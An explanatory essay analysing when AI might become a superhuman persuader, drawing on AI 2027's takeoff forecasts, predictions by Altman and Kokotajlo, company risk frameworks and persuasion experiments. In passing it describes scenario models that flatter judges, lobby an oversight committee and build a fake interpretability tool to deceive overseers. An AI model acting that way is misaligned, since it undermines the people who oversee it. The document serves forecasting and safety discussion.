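The best persuader among 8 billion people would be about 6.3 standard deviations above average. Among a thousand times as many people, the best would be about 7.3 standard deviations above average. That difference of one standard deviation is the gap between an average person and someone who beats 84% of the population. An AI with that advantage over our best persuader would count as superhuman, but the advantage would be small. To get further, an AI has to be a different kind of persuader from any human.

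Kokotajlo and Lifland use almost the same argument for research taste, and they do take this extra step. They speculate that a thousand or a million Earths would contain someone with perhaps ten times the research taste of today's best scientists. They add that human minds are only a small part of all possible minds, so AI could go further still. They call this reasoning highly speculative and are confident only that the limit probably isn't exactly at the level of the best human.

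Their version has two advantages over Alexander's. They think research taste is heavy-tailed, so the best people are much further ahead than a bell curve would predict. They also have a little data from eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose median estimate was that a company made up entirely of its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one made up of its median researchers. Alexander offers no such estimate for charisma, and because charisma has no standard unit, it is hard to know whether the most charismatic people are bunched together.

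Success at persuasion also depends on the listener. If a superb lobbyist already wins nine out of ten winnable votes, a perfect one can win only one more. Some listeners have good reasons to say no, or have decided not to trust the speaker, as China's leaders have when they receive Safer-4's warning. An AI's persuasive skill could therefore keep rising well past Clinton's while its results level off.

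Alexander's conclusion is more modest than the starship example suggests. He means something like one to three steps further along a line that runs from an ordinary person through a really good salesman to Steve Jobs, and he worries that readers will hear "godlike hypnosis" and dismiss the idea. The objections above do not rule out persuasion at the level he describes.

### Which explanation fits the text better

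Alexander also writes that "persuasion and politics are trainable skills", by which he means that people and machines can learn them. He goes on to say that superintelligences better than humans at all trainable skills will generally get what they want. His argument would hold for a very good general learner even if no company trained it for charisma, so the quote doesn't support the training explanation.

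In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain trains Safer-2 with a new method that rewards having the right goals instead of merely appearing to have them, which should remove much of the accidental practice in impressing judges. The skills of its successor, Safer-3, still centre on AI research. Yet Safer-3 could beat the CIA at mass influence campaigns, and by then it is also better than top human experts at nearly everything else.

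The comparison favours general ability as the source of superhuman persuasion in the story. It isn't a clean comparison, because later models may retain some of what earlier ones learned, and it is evidence only of what the authors believe. The reward for pleasing judges explains what the misaligned models do with their skill better than it explains where the skill comes from. Agent-3 is already skilled at flattery seven months before any model in the story is clearly a superhuman persuader.

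## Why does persuasion have no milestone of its own in the forecast?

Persuasion has no milestone because the forecast behind AI 2027 is meant to predict how fast AI research can speed itself up, and persuading people does little to accelerate that research. Only the last milestone covers persuasion, because it requires an AI to be much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project has since rebuilt the forecast. The new version doesn't mention persuasion either, but one of its milestones short of superintelligence covers most of it.

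### How the takeoff forecast works

*Takeoff Forecast* assumes that OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimates how long the rest of the sequence would take. For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how many years OpenBrain's human researchers would need without using the new AI in their research or getting extra chips. They then divide that number by the progress multiplier.

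| Step | Human-only years (median) | 80% interval | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 1.5 to 10 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 2.3 to 380 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 2.4 to 1,000,000 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

An 80% interval is a range with a four-in-five chance of containing the right answer. The 15% in the first row is the chance that the first superhuman coder is also a superhuman researcher.

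The multiplier grows during each step, so a single division isn't quite enough. Suppose it grows exponentially from $a$ to $b$ as the work progresses. A step of $Y$ human-only years then takes

$$T = \frac{Y}{a \ln(b/a)}\left(1 - \frac{a}{b}\right)$$

calendar years. For the last step, with 95 years and a multiplier that rises from 250 to 2,000, this gives 0.16 years. Nearly a century of human research fits into about two months. For the step from SAR to SIAR the formula gives 0.3 years, so it reproduces both medians from the authors' simulation.

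The 19 years come from a rule about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each doubling of all the effort ever spent on AI algorithms improves an AI's research ability by a fixed factor. In their example, it takes 10 years of human effort to reach an AI as good as OpenBrain's median researcher, and 5 more to match its best. Total effort has grown by a factor of 1.5. The next milestone is twice as far away, so effort has to grow by that factor twice:

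$$15 \times 1.5^2 - 15 \approx 19$$

If matching the best researcher had taken 10 years instead of 5, the same rule would give 60. So small changes in a guessed input make a big difference, and they compound in the step to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the million years at the top of that interval is probably too high. They keep it because software progress might nearly stop before superintelligence if nobody adds chips.

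### What the multiplier leaves out

All the evidence for the multipliers concerns research, so an AI would score no higher on them for being good at persuasion. For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods. Adding up the ways such an AI could save time gave a multiplier of 417, which they found too high to believe. Two estimates based on surveys of AI researchers gave 26 and 24, and they settled on 25. One of the survey questions was how much slower the respondents' work would go with a tenth of the computing power. To get from 25 to 250, they squared the gap in research taste between a company's best and median researchers, which their own survey put at 3.25.

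A good lobbyist could still speed up AI progress, for example by getting a power plant approved or an export licence granted so that the company could run more chips. The forecast wouldn't include this effect either, because it holds computing power fixed. Agent-5's political skill could therefore greatly change the second half of the story without changing the forecast date of any milestone.

Artificial superintelligence implies superhuman persuasion, so superhuman persuasion could arrive no later than artificial superintelligence. An AI could reach any of the three earlier milestones with or without it. The forecast would have been consistent with a chatbot that beat every human persuader in 2025, or with an Agent-5 that was very bad at persuading people until the last week of November 2027. The simulation has no variable for how far other skills lag behind AI research.

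### Half a jump for everything else

One number in the forecast does bear on persuasion: the half-jump for extending superintelligence from AI research to all other cognitive tasks. A full jump, from SAR to SIAR, takes 19 human-only years, so half of one takes 9.5. At the SIAR multiplier of 250, that comes to

$$\frac{9.5}{250} \times 365 \approx 14 \text{ days}$$

Under the forecast's central estimates, an AI that is superintelligent only at AI research would need about two weeks to become superintelligent at everything else, including persuasion.

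The calculation is only illustrative, because the multiplier rises along the way, which shortens the time, while diminishing returns lengthen it. Under the forecast's formula for diminishing returns, a half-jump that starts at SIAR requires about 17 human-only years instead of 9.5, or 25 days at a constant multiplier of 250. If the multiplier doubles over the same stretch, the time falls to 18 days. If the AI first pulls further ahead in AI research and broadens out afterwards, the half-jump requires 38 human-only years, but the multiplier is then between 1,000 and 2,000, so it takes 10 days. Any of these times is short enough to fit between two meetings of the Oversight Committee.

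These estimates all depend on the half-jump being about right. Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval for the whole step from SIAR to ASI is 0.3 to 7.5 jumps, and that step could take from four days to more than a century. The two weeks is also the time needed to gain a vast lead over the best human persuader, and a slight lead would take less.

The story is faster than the forecast it is based on. Agent-5 reaches artificial superintelligence in December 2027, while the simulation's median date is April 2028. The story's timing matches the sum of the three median steps in the table, which is about nine months, counted from March 2027. The simulation's median is later because each step has a long tail of possible delays, which makes the median of the total longer than the sum of the medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland had fixed the story's dates before they finished adjusting the forecast, and they consider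 those dates nearly as plausible as their medians. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland also says that making the story's takeoff twice as slow would have required a lot of rewriting.

The four-month difference is especially important for persuasion. The forecast and the story both put the superintelligent AI researcher in November 2027, when Agent-5 takes up office politics. Superintelligence follows one month later in the story, but five months later on the forecast's median dates. On those dates, superhuman persuasion would arrive well before superintelligence, even though Agent-5's social skills would be the same.

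### The bottleneck objection

Some critics of the half-jump doubt that research skill carries over so easily. *Takeoff Forecast* divides all the work by the multiplier, as if everything an AI needed to learn were a problem in software research. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that fields such as business planning and legal analysis may each need their own training data and ways of judging results, probably with help from human experts. If nobody can tell good output from bad on a subjective task, faster progress elsewhere won't make the AI better at it. The essay singles out the half-jump passage as a chain of guesses, each dependent on the one before.

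The title refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If one part of a job can't go faster, it limits the speed of the whole job, however fast the rest becomes. A task that takes up 10% of researchers' time and can't be automated would limit the speed-up to tenfold.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered this argument for AI research. An AI that is no faster at running experiments can still more than double the rate of progress if it chooses much better experiments, so the slow part doesn't set a fixed limit. They also expect AI-generated synthetic data to replace much of the data that now has to come from people. In the comments on the essay, the AI 2027 team replied that the forecast already allows for bottlenecks, though with a lot of uncertainty. One reply added that automation will probably be less uneven across fields than the essay's author assumes, because research taste is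 the key skill and works in many domains. The author conceded that the point about Amdahl's law came mainly from misreading how much the milestones include.

That settles less for persuasion than for AI research. Good judgement about experiments would help an AI choose which approach to try on a hesitant official, and the AI might need far fewer attempts than a human lobbyist. But a committee that needs a month to react to a proposal still needs a month when the multiplier is 250, which is longer than the whole 14 days. Running thousands of copies helps only with quick reactions, such as email replies. In the same reply, the AI 2027 team says that data collection should probably be treated separately from the multiplier, and for persuasion, most data collection consists of watching how people respond. The two-week figure therefore holds only if Agent-5 can learn nearly everything from old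 messages and simulated people.

Other critics think the order could be wrong. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research group Epoch have argued that AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that it might be automated after most other work. Superhuman persuasion could then easily come before the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that the abilities are broad, but they expect AI research to be automated early anyway, because companies most want to automate it, the data is easy to get, and the work is purely cognitive. Companies that sell chatbots also have an enormous supply of conversations, though, so easy access to data is a better reason to expect AI research before robotics than before persuasion.

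Because AI research is so broad, one commenter on the essay expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. If that is right, the SAR milestone implies that the first superhuman persuader would appear by August 2027 in the story, or soon after. But SAR's formal definition doesn't require superhuman persuasion, and AI 2027 doesn't depict it either, since Agent-4 fails to persuade a handful of suspicious researchers.

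### The milestones in the new model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project revised the milestones and replaced the old forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which covers the whole period from the present to superintelligence and allows for growth in computing power.

| Milestone | Definition in the AI Futures Model | What it implies about persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Can replace an AI company's entire coding staff | Nothing |
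| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Fully automates AI research, with research taste equal to the best human's | Nothing |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Leads the best human researcher by twice that person's lead over the median one | Nothing |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Probably expert level |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Leads the best human by twice that person's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Almost certainly superhuman |

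The Automated Coder is easier to reach than the superhuman coder was, because it only has to match the human coders and doesn't also have to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous. SAR no longer has that requirement either.

TED-AI, an added milestone, is the only one short of superintelligence that includes persuasion. Its test is fairly concrete. A system placed in the present day, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, would have to be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. Many of those jobs consist largely of persuasion. Telephone fundraisers, software salespeople and public relations writers can all work from home, and a TED-AI would have to do nearly all such jobs as well as the top experts.

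Even so, TED-AI is a poor marker for superhuman persuasion. It only requires matching the best humans, while superhuman persuasion means beating them. It also excludes face-to-face persuasion, which probably includes much of the lobbying that matters in AI 2027. And the remaining 5% of remote jobs could be the ones that need the most social skill. The definition of superintelligence now allows exceptions too. In the old forecast it covered "every cognitive task", and now it covers virtually all of them. An ASI therefore no longer has to be a superhuman persuader by definition, although it would be odd if it weren't.

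The new model doesn't measure social skill on the way to these milestones, either. The AI Futures Project calculates its general milestones "very roughly", by converting ability at AI research into ability at everything else, which is a more elaborate version of the old half-jump. The project later published Lifland's account of why his forecasts differ from Kokotajlo's. In it, Lifland says the most important setting for takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves at research taste. Changing only this setting from Kokotajlo's value to Lifland's lengthens the time from AC to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

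### The current dates

Takeoff is slower in the AI Futures Model than in the old forecast. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence is as fast as the old median of about a year. Lifland told AXRP that his own median from AC to ASI is two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than about ten. His median from AC to TED-AI is 1.25 years. In AI 2027, the equivalent of the full period from AC to ASI lasts nine months. A longer takeoff leaves more time for superhuman persuasion to arrive before superintelligence, and for people to notice it.

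The forecast date for coding automation first moved later and has since moved earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AC went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which suggests that they still expect general ability to follow closely behind research ability. Kokotajlo's reasons for the change include no evidence about general skills.

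At that point the model still relied on a single trend, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had objected in February that one uncertain setting, which controls whether the trend accelerates, could move AC from 2028 to 2049. METR measures the trend, so its criticism deserves some weight.

In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways of dating AC, using company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI help. Kokotajlo's estimates for uplift show how the method works. He thinks engineers now work at twice their unaided speed, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that AC corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

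$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

and puts AC in about May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates. Brendan Halstead, the update's third forecaster, was less confident and gave AC a 60% chance by January 2030. These forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

The August update also compared AI 2027 with what had happened since publication, and found that real progress was running at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Kokotajlo works with 75%, which would put AC in mid-2027. Persuasion isn't among the quantities used to estimate this pace, but applying the same slowdown gives a rough date for it. In the scenario, Agent-5 takes up office politics 31 months after AI 2027 came out. At 70% to 90% of the pace, that would happen between February and December 2028, if persuasion kept its place in the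 sequence and the delay affected every stage equally.

That range may already be too late. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

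## Who expected superhuman persuasion to come first, and why?

Sam Altman made the best-known prediction that superhuman persuasion would come early, in a single sentence with no argument. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, argued in 2020 and 2021 that AI might become a powerful tool for changing minds before it could do most other human work. By 2026 he thought he had basically got the propaganda part wrong. His original reasons still hold up fairly well for persuading large numbers of people, but they are much weaker for winning over a small committee, which is the kind of persuasion AI 2027 depends on.

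### Altman's two remarks

In late October 2023, Altman posted on X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The copy of the post in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* is time-stamped 1:19 a.m. on 25 October. That is probably British time, since Benzinga's *ChatGPT Creator Sam Altman Raises AI Anxiety With Latest Prediction* dates the post to the Tuesday, which was 24 October.

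Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general. He would still be right if AI matched people at everything before becoming a superhuman persuader, as long as general superhuman ability came much later. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) paraphrases him as expecting superhuman persuasion long before general intelligence, which is a stronger claim. Altman didn't specify what kind of persuasion he meant or how long "well before" was, so it's hard to know what would prove him wrong.

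According to the same article, events in 2025 proved Altman right. Most of its evidence concerns people who formed intense attachments to chatbots, including users whose delusions got worse because the chatbot kept agreeing with them. On this view, a chatbot can persuade people without being brilliant because it is always available, never gets tired and nearly always takes the user's side, which no human could do for millions of people. But strengthening a belief someone already holds is easier than changing it, and none of these cases includes a comparison with a skilled human persuader. The few experiments the article cites are better evidence for Altman's claim.

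In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded on 17 October 2025, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that chatbot-induced psychosis was very rare and that OpenAI could deal with it. By then he was more worried that AI might take over the world by accident. He said most people who think about AI safety worry either about bad people using AI or about an AI that deliberately seizes power. In his scenario, the whole world talks to one model, which keeps learning from those conversations and subtly convinces its users of something, though neither the model nor anyone else intends this.

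This wouldn't take superhuman skill in any single conversation. People normally get advice from many sources, whose biases partly cancel out. Suppose that each of $N$ people has a separate adviser, who pushes them one way or the other by a random amount of typical size $s$. If the advisers are independent, average opinion moves by only about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Average opinion moves by a thousandth of $s$ with a million independent advisers, and by the full $s$ if everyone shares one adviser. Human advisers are far from independent, since they read the same news, but one model advising hundreds of millions of people would still be an unusually uniform influence.

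Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people hard to persuade, so he worries about this less than many of his friends do. Altman said he hoped Cowen was right. Their views are compatible, because a professor who notices the students who won't change their minds can still miss a shift of a point or two across a whole population, which is too small to see in any one person.

### Kokotajlo's persuasion tools

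Three years before Altman's post, Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Persuasion Tools* that powerful AI persuasion might come before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. The tools he described were much narrower than Agent-5. An "analyzer" works out which messages succeed with which audiences, a "feeder" chooses what news people see, a chatbot talks to people directly, and a "coach" follows a conversation and tells a human persuader what to say next. Weak versions of most of these already existed, and Kokotajlo thought that a chatbot not smart enough to be good company might still make a good coach.

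He argued mainly that persuasion is "not an AGI-complete problem", meaning that an AI could get good at it without being good at everything. He thought there was a lot of room for improvement, because some techniques work only in a precise form that no human has enough conversations to discover. In his invented example, a tool with records of millions of conversations learns how to argue for machine rights. It challenges people of a certain type to justify their prejudice against machine consciousness, waits until they are flustered, makes sympathetic noises and changes the subject. A week later, about half of them accept an argument that would otherwise have persuaded only one in ten.

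Kokotajlo expected gradual progress and improving defences, with a moderate decline in society's ability to reason together, rather than mass hypnosis. But he thought even moderate effects could matter a lot, for instance if a coach made requests 30% more likely to succeed. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment.

Kokotajlo argued that AI persuasion might have large effects before AGI, even without superhuman skill, which is a different claim from Altman's. For example, an AI coach that makes an average campaigner 30% more successful could swing an election without outperforming the best human campaigner.

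By 2024 in his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, companies are training very large models to persuade. Political campaigns reward the models when random polling finds that their content moves people towards a chosen opinion. Chatbots get part of their reward for convincing users to hold "better" views. By 2026 the propaganda has improved surprisingly fast, and the internet has split into four territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda, controlled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Western governments are gridlocked because their politicians are products of the same environment.

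Apart from persuasion, the AI systems in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", are weak. In 2024 they lose track of long tasks and do not deceive anyone cleverly. Useful assistants arrive only in 2026 and have no visible effect on economic growth. Persuasion comes first because people want it, collect data on it and reward models for it. In AI 2027, OpenBrain trains its models for AI research instead, so much of the difference in timing between the two scenarios comes from what the companies choose to train their models to do.

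### What became of the propaganda forecast

Kokotajlo had begun to doubt the propaganda forecast long before Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it had failed. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo wrote that he was a bit less concerned about AI propaganda than before and wasn't sure why.

He gave a fuller account to the journalist Clara Collier when they went through the old scenario together (Collier, 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*). He said that AI propaganda did happen, but not to the extent he had feared. His usual explanation is that governments, companies and political parties were slower to misuse the technology than he expected, but he told Collier that this might not be true and that he was confused. He also suggested that he had extrapolated too much from 2021, when many technology companies leaned left and seemed to be using content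 moderation to influence public debate. That later went out of fashion, and some of the companies switched sides.

Kokotajlo remains very unsure how much AI propaganda influences people. The people who run bot farms don't publish papers about them, so he thinks the influence could be as large as he predicted without anyone realising, or it could be negligible. He thinks a company that wanted to influence its users would bias its model very slightly, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. He doubts that companies are doing this, partly because no whistleblower has come forward.

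The most visible part of the forecast, an internet divided into propaganda territories, clearly did not come true. That is weaker evidence about AI's abilities than it might seem, because Kokotajlo had predicted both that models could learn to persuade and that powerful organisations would train them to do it on a large scale. If nobody has seriously tried training a model on opinion polls, we don't know how well it would work.

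One of Kokotajlo's forecasts about social skill came true early. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, and a system called Cicero played well against people in 2022. He thinks this success was limited because Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing an AI. As he remembers it, the developers kept Cicero anonymous because people who knew might have tricked it into giving up everything it had.

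He doesn't tell Collier why AI 2027 moves persuasion so much later. He has said elsewhere that the team cut many subplots from AI 2027, partly for lack of space, but he hasn't said whether propaganda was one of them. The failure of the earlier forecast may well have made him more cautious.

### Why persuasion might come early

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people argue, preach, flirt and sell things, so they begin with examples of almost every persuasive technique. Persuading people by text also doesn't require a robot or a laboratory. Kokotajlo pointed out in 2020 that language models could cheaply measure things like a user's ideology, which gives developers a training target. Training on human ratings also gives models some unintended practice at persuasion, as it does for OpenBrain's models in AI 2027.

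Persuasion also attracts a lot of money. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* puts the digital advertising industry at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and propaganda at tens of billions. Entertainment companies have their own reasons to build attractive, realistic characters, which could later be used to persuade people.

The same essay argues that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than the media do. An AI companion, tutor or therapist might therefore have a large effect on people's views without being a superhuman persuader, because people spend so much time with it. It could also remember what a user cares about and adapt its arguments, whereas a human canvasser has a few minutes on a doorstep and usually knows very little about the person who answers.

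The number of conversations may be the biggest advantage of all. Suppose a company wants to know which of two approaches changes more minds. By a standard rule of thumb, it has to try each approach in about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

conversations, where $p$ is the average success rate and $d$ is the difference between the two approaches. This gives the company a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. In Kokotajlo's example, where a trick raises the success rate from 10% to 50%, about 21 conversations per approach are enough. To detect an improvement from 10% to 11%, the company needs about 15,000 per approach.

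No human persuader could run the larger test alone. But Altman told Cowen that 10% of the world, about 800 million people, would use ChatGPT that week. If each of them had one conversation, ChatGPT would reach the required 30,000 in less than half a minute. A company could find thousands of small improvements this way and combine them.

AI 2027's Oversight Committee, by contrast, has only ten members, too few for Agent-5 to run even the smaller test. Lessons from millions of strangers also might not transfer to officials who know one another and have careers at stake. The advantage of scale is therefore a good reason to expect early superhuman persuasion in advertising, fundraising or mass campaigning, but not in office politics.

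### Why it might come late

The calculation assumes that the company can see whether a conversation worked. The company can see the user's next reply to the chatbot, but not whether the user still holds the new opinion a month later or votes differently. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario solves this problem with polls. In a 2026 discussion with Collier, he called it a substantial technical problem, because a company would have to measure whether it had really influenced someone and then train on the result. Collier added that this would be very hard to do as quickly as training requires. Kokotajlo thought it would be harder for OpenAI than for Google, which has access to more of its users' data.

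Some results of persuasion are much easier to see than others. Someone at OpenAI told Kokotajlo that its product teams were basically training ChatGPT to keep users and get them to upgrade their subscriptions. This is second-hand but plausible, because a company can count renewals and upgrades. If training makes AI a superhuman persuader early, it will probably happen first in areas like sales and donations, where success shows up quickly in the data, and later with political beliefs.

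Human ratings are a misleading signal too, because people tend to give high ratings to answers they agree with. A model can therefore score well without changing anyone's mind. Collier also noted that attempts to give models strong political views have had limited success. Chatbots from different companies, and even different countries, take similar positions on many controversial questions, probably because they learn from similar texts. Kokotajlo thought this was plausible but pointed out that a blatantly partisan chatbot would be a clumsy way to persuade people.

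Audiences also adapt. Kokotajlo opened his 2020 essay with another writer's suggestion that people may already treat arguments as a security risk, ignoring the reasoning and looking for signs that the speaker is on their side. Better arguments would make little difference to such people. Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that chatbots may add little to disinformation, because human activists already write anti-vaccine material for different audiences, and once there are ten versions of an argument, another hundred may not achieve much. This is fairly convincing for articles and posts, but less so for a chatbot that can answer each reader's objection.

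Cowen's remark that people are hard to persuade is a good reason to expect small effects, but it is little evidence about when AI will overtake the best human persuaders, because they face the same resistance. If the best canvasser changes 2% of minds and an AI changes 4%, the AI is a superhuman persuader even though it fails to persuade 96% of people.

Trust is a more serious obstacle to the kind of persuasion in AI 2027, because it takes time to build and even a very clever speaker can't hurry it much. In his Conversations with Tyler interview, Altman expected AI to be able to make most of a chief executive's decisions fairly soon, but thought society might take much longer to get comfortable with it. He said people trust other people much more than AI, even when this is irrational. He also said that users had consistently named ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology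 company. OpenAI has a reason to protect that trust. Altman thought that if ChatGPT took money to recommend a worse hotel over a better one, the damage to its relationship with users would probably be catastrophic.

*Risks from AI persuasion* expects persuasive technologies to take several years to spread and have their effects, so they would matter only if the rest of AI advances fairly slowly. AI 2027's nine-month takeoff would leave little time for people to develop long-term relationships with AI companions, unless they had done so before it began.

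### How AI companies have tracked persuasion

OpenAI began testing for persuasion as a danger in its own right in 2023. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it handles severe risks from its models, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each category had its own scale, from low to critical. A model could therefore reach the top level for persuasion while remaining unremarkable at everything else, so the framework allowed for roughly the order that Altman had predicted.

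The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a model at the top level, "critical", could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. That is close to unlimited persuasion, and far beyond what a superhuman lobbyist would need.

In April 2025, twelve days after AI 2027 came out, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk has to meet five criteria before the company tracks it:

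- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure abilities that closely track that harm.
- The harm is severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm is new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or impossible to put right.

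OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit, without saying which criteria it failed. The last two are probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, because propaganda is very old and usually does its damage slowly. But these criteria suit sudden disasters better than the gradual, accidental persuasion that Altman described to Cowen six months later. If a popular model slowly changed what everyone believed, nobody could say when the harm occurred.

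OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws and technical standards for showing where online content comes from. It promised to keep studying how persuasive its models are and to investigate influence operations that use them. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's summary of the changes, also mentions restrictions on using the company's products for political campaigning or lobbying. Such rules apply to customers, so they would not obviously have stopped Agent-5, which lobbies for the company that built it.

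Some outside experts criticised the change. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. Mowshowitz agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but did not think this excused OpenAI from testing for it. His best evidence is the company's old threshold, which described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model would surely be capable of severe harm, so dropping the category makes sense only if OpenAI thinks such a model is very unlikely, or that it would notice one in some other way.

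The OpenAI framework might catch part of the problem through its separate list of areas for further research. These include a model's ability to carry out long plans by itself, including by tricking people into helping it, and its ability to undermine safeguards, for example through deception. Agent-5's fake interpretability tool would fit the second area better than it would have fitted the old persuasion category. OpenAI also began tracking AI self-improvement separately. One sign of the critical level is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is close to AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI has no comparable formal threshold for persuasion.

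Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to the capabilities for which it sets warning levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). The new level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. The company said that the addition put its earlier research on manipulation into practice and that it would keep working on ways to measure the risk. Measurement is difficult partly because the same skill can be useful. In the University of Birmingham article, Dawn Bloxwich, a director at Google DeepMind, gives the example of persuading people to eat better.

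Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in February 2026, also lists harmful manipulation among its capability thresholds. OpenAI brought the subject back in a limited way that year in its own *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules. Harmful manipulation is one of the document's four risk categories. The bar for harm is lower than in the Preparedness Framework, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Manipulation is the only category without tiers describing increasingly dangerous models, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

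Monitoring makes sense for influence operations, which leave traces in how people use a product. It would help less against a model that persuades the company's own staff before release, as Agent-5 does. When OpenAI announced the new document, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework, which still leaves out persuasion, remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

OpenAI is revising the Preparedness Framework again because of hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the plan on 18 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI cited a security incident involving the AI firm Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the critical level for hacking. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach that level. Its *Path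 to Astra*, which announced this conclusion, still referred readers to the April 2025 framework.

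## In real models, does persuasive power come from scale or from training?

In short conversations about politics, training affects a model's persuasive power more than size does. But the largest gain researchers have measured came from an ordinary update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which OpenAI is not known to have trained for persuasion. So a company might make a model much more persuasive without trying to.

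"Scale" in this research means the computing power used in pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. It is only a rough measure of general ability, because post-training also makes models better at maths, coding and most other things. So even if post-training affects persuasion more than scale does, persuasive power could still come from general ability, as it mostly does in AI 2027.

### The largest experiment

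The best evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. They ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. An effect of 10 points means participants ended up 10 points closer to the model's side than a control group that had no such conversation.

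The effects partly lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original change.

### What size adds

To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a range of open models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.83 points. Across all the models, including those that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the trend was

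$$\text{effect} \approx a + 1.59 \log_{10} C$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in pre-training and $a$ is a constant. Each extra 1.59 points therefore costs ten times as much computing power as the last. Leading models at the time had an effect of 10.6 points, so the trend predicts about 12.2 for a model with ten times the computing power and 13.8 for one with a hundred times.

Among the companies' own models, size was a poor guide. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are thought to be much larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the March one, managed only 8.6. A direct comparison put the gap between the two versions at 3.5 points. To get that much from size alone, OpenAI would have needed

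$$10^{3.5/1.59} \approx 160$$

times the computing power.

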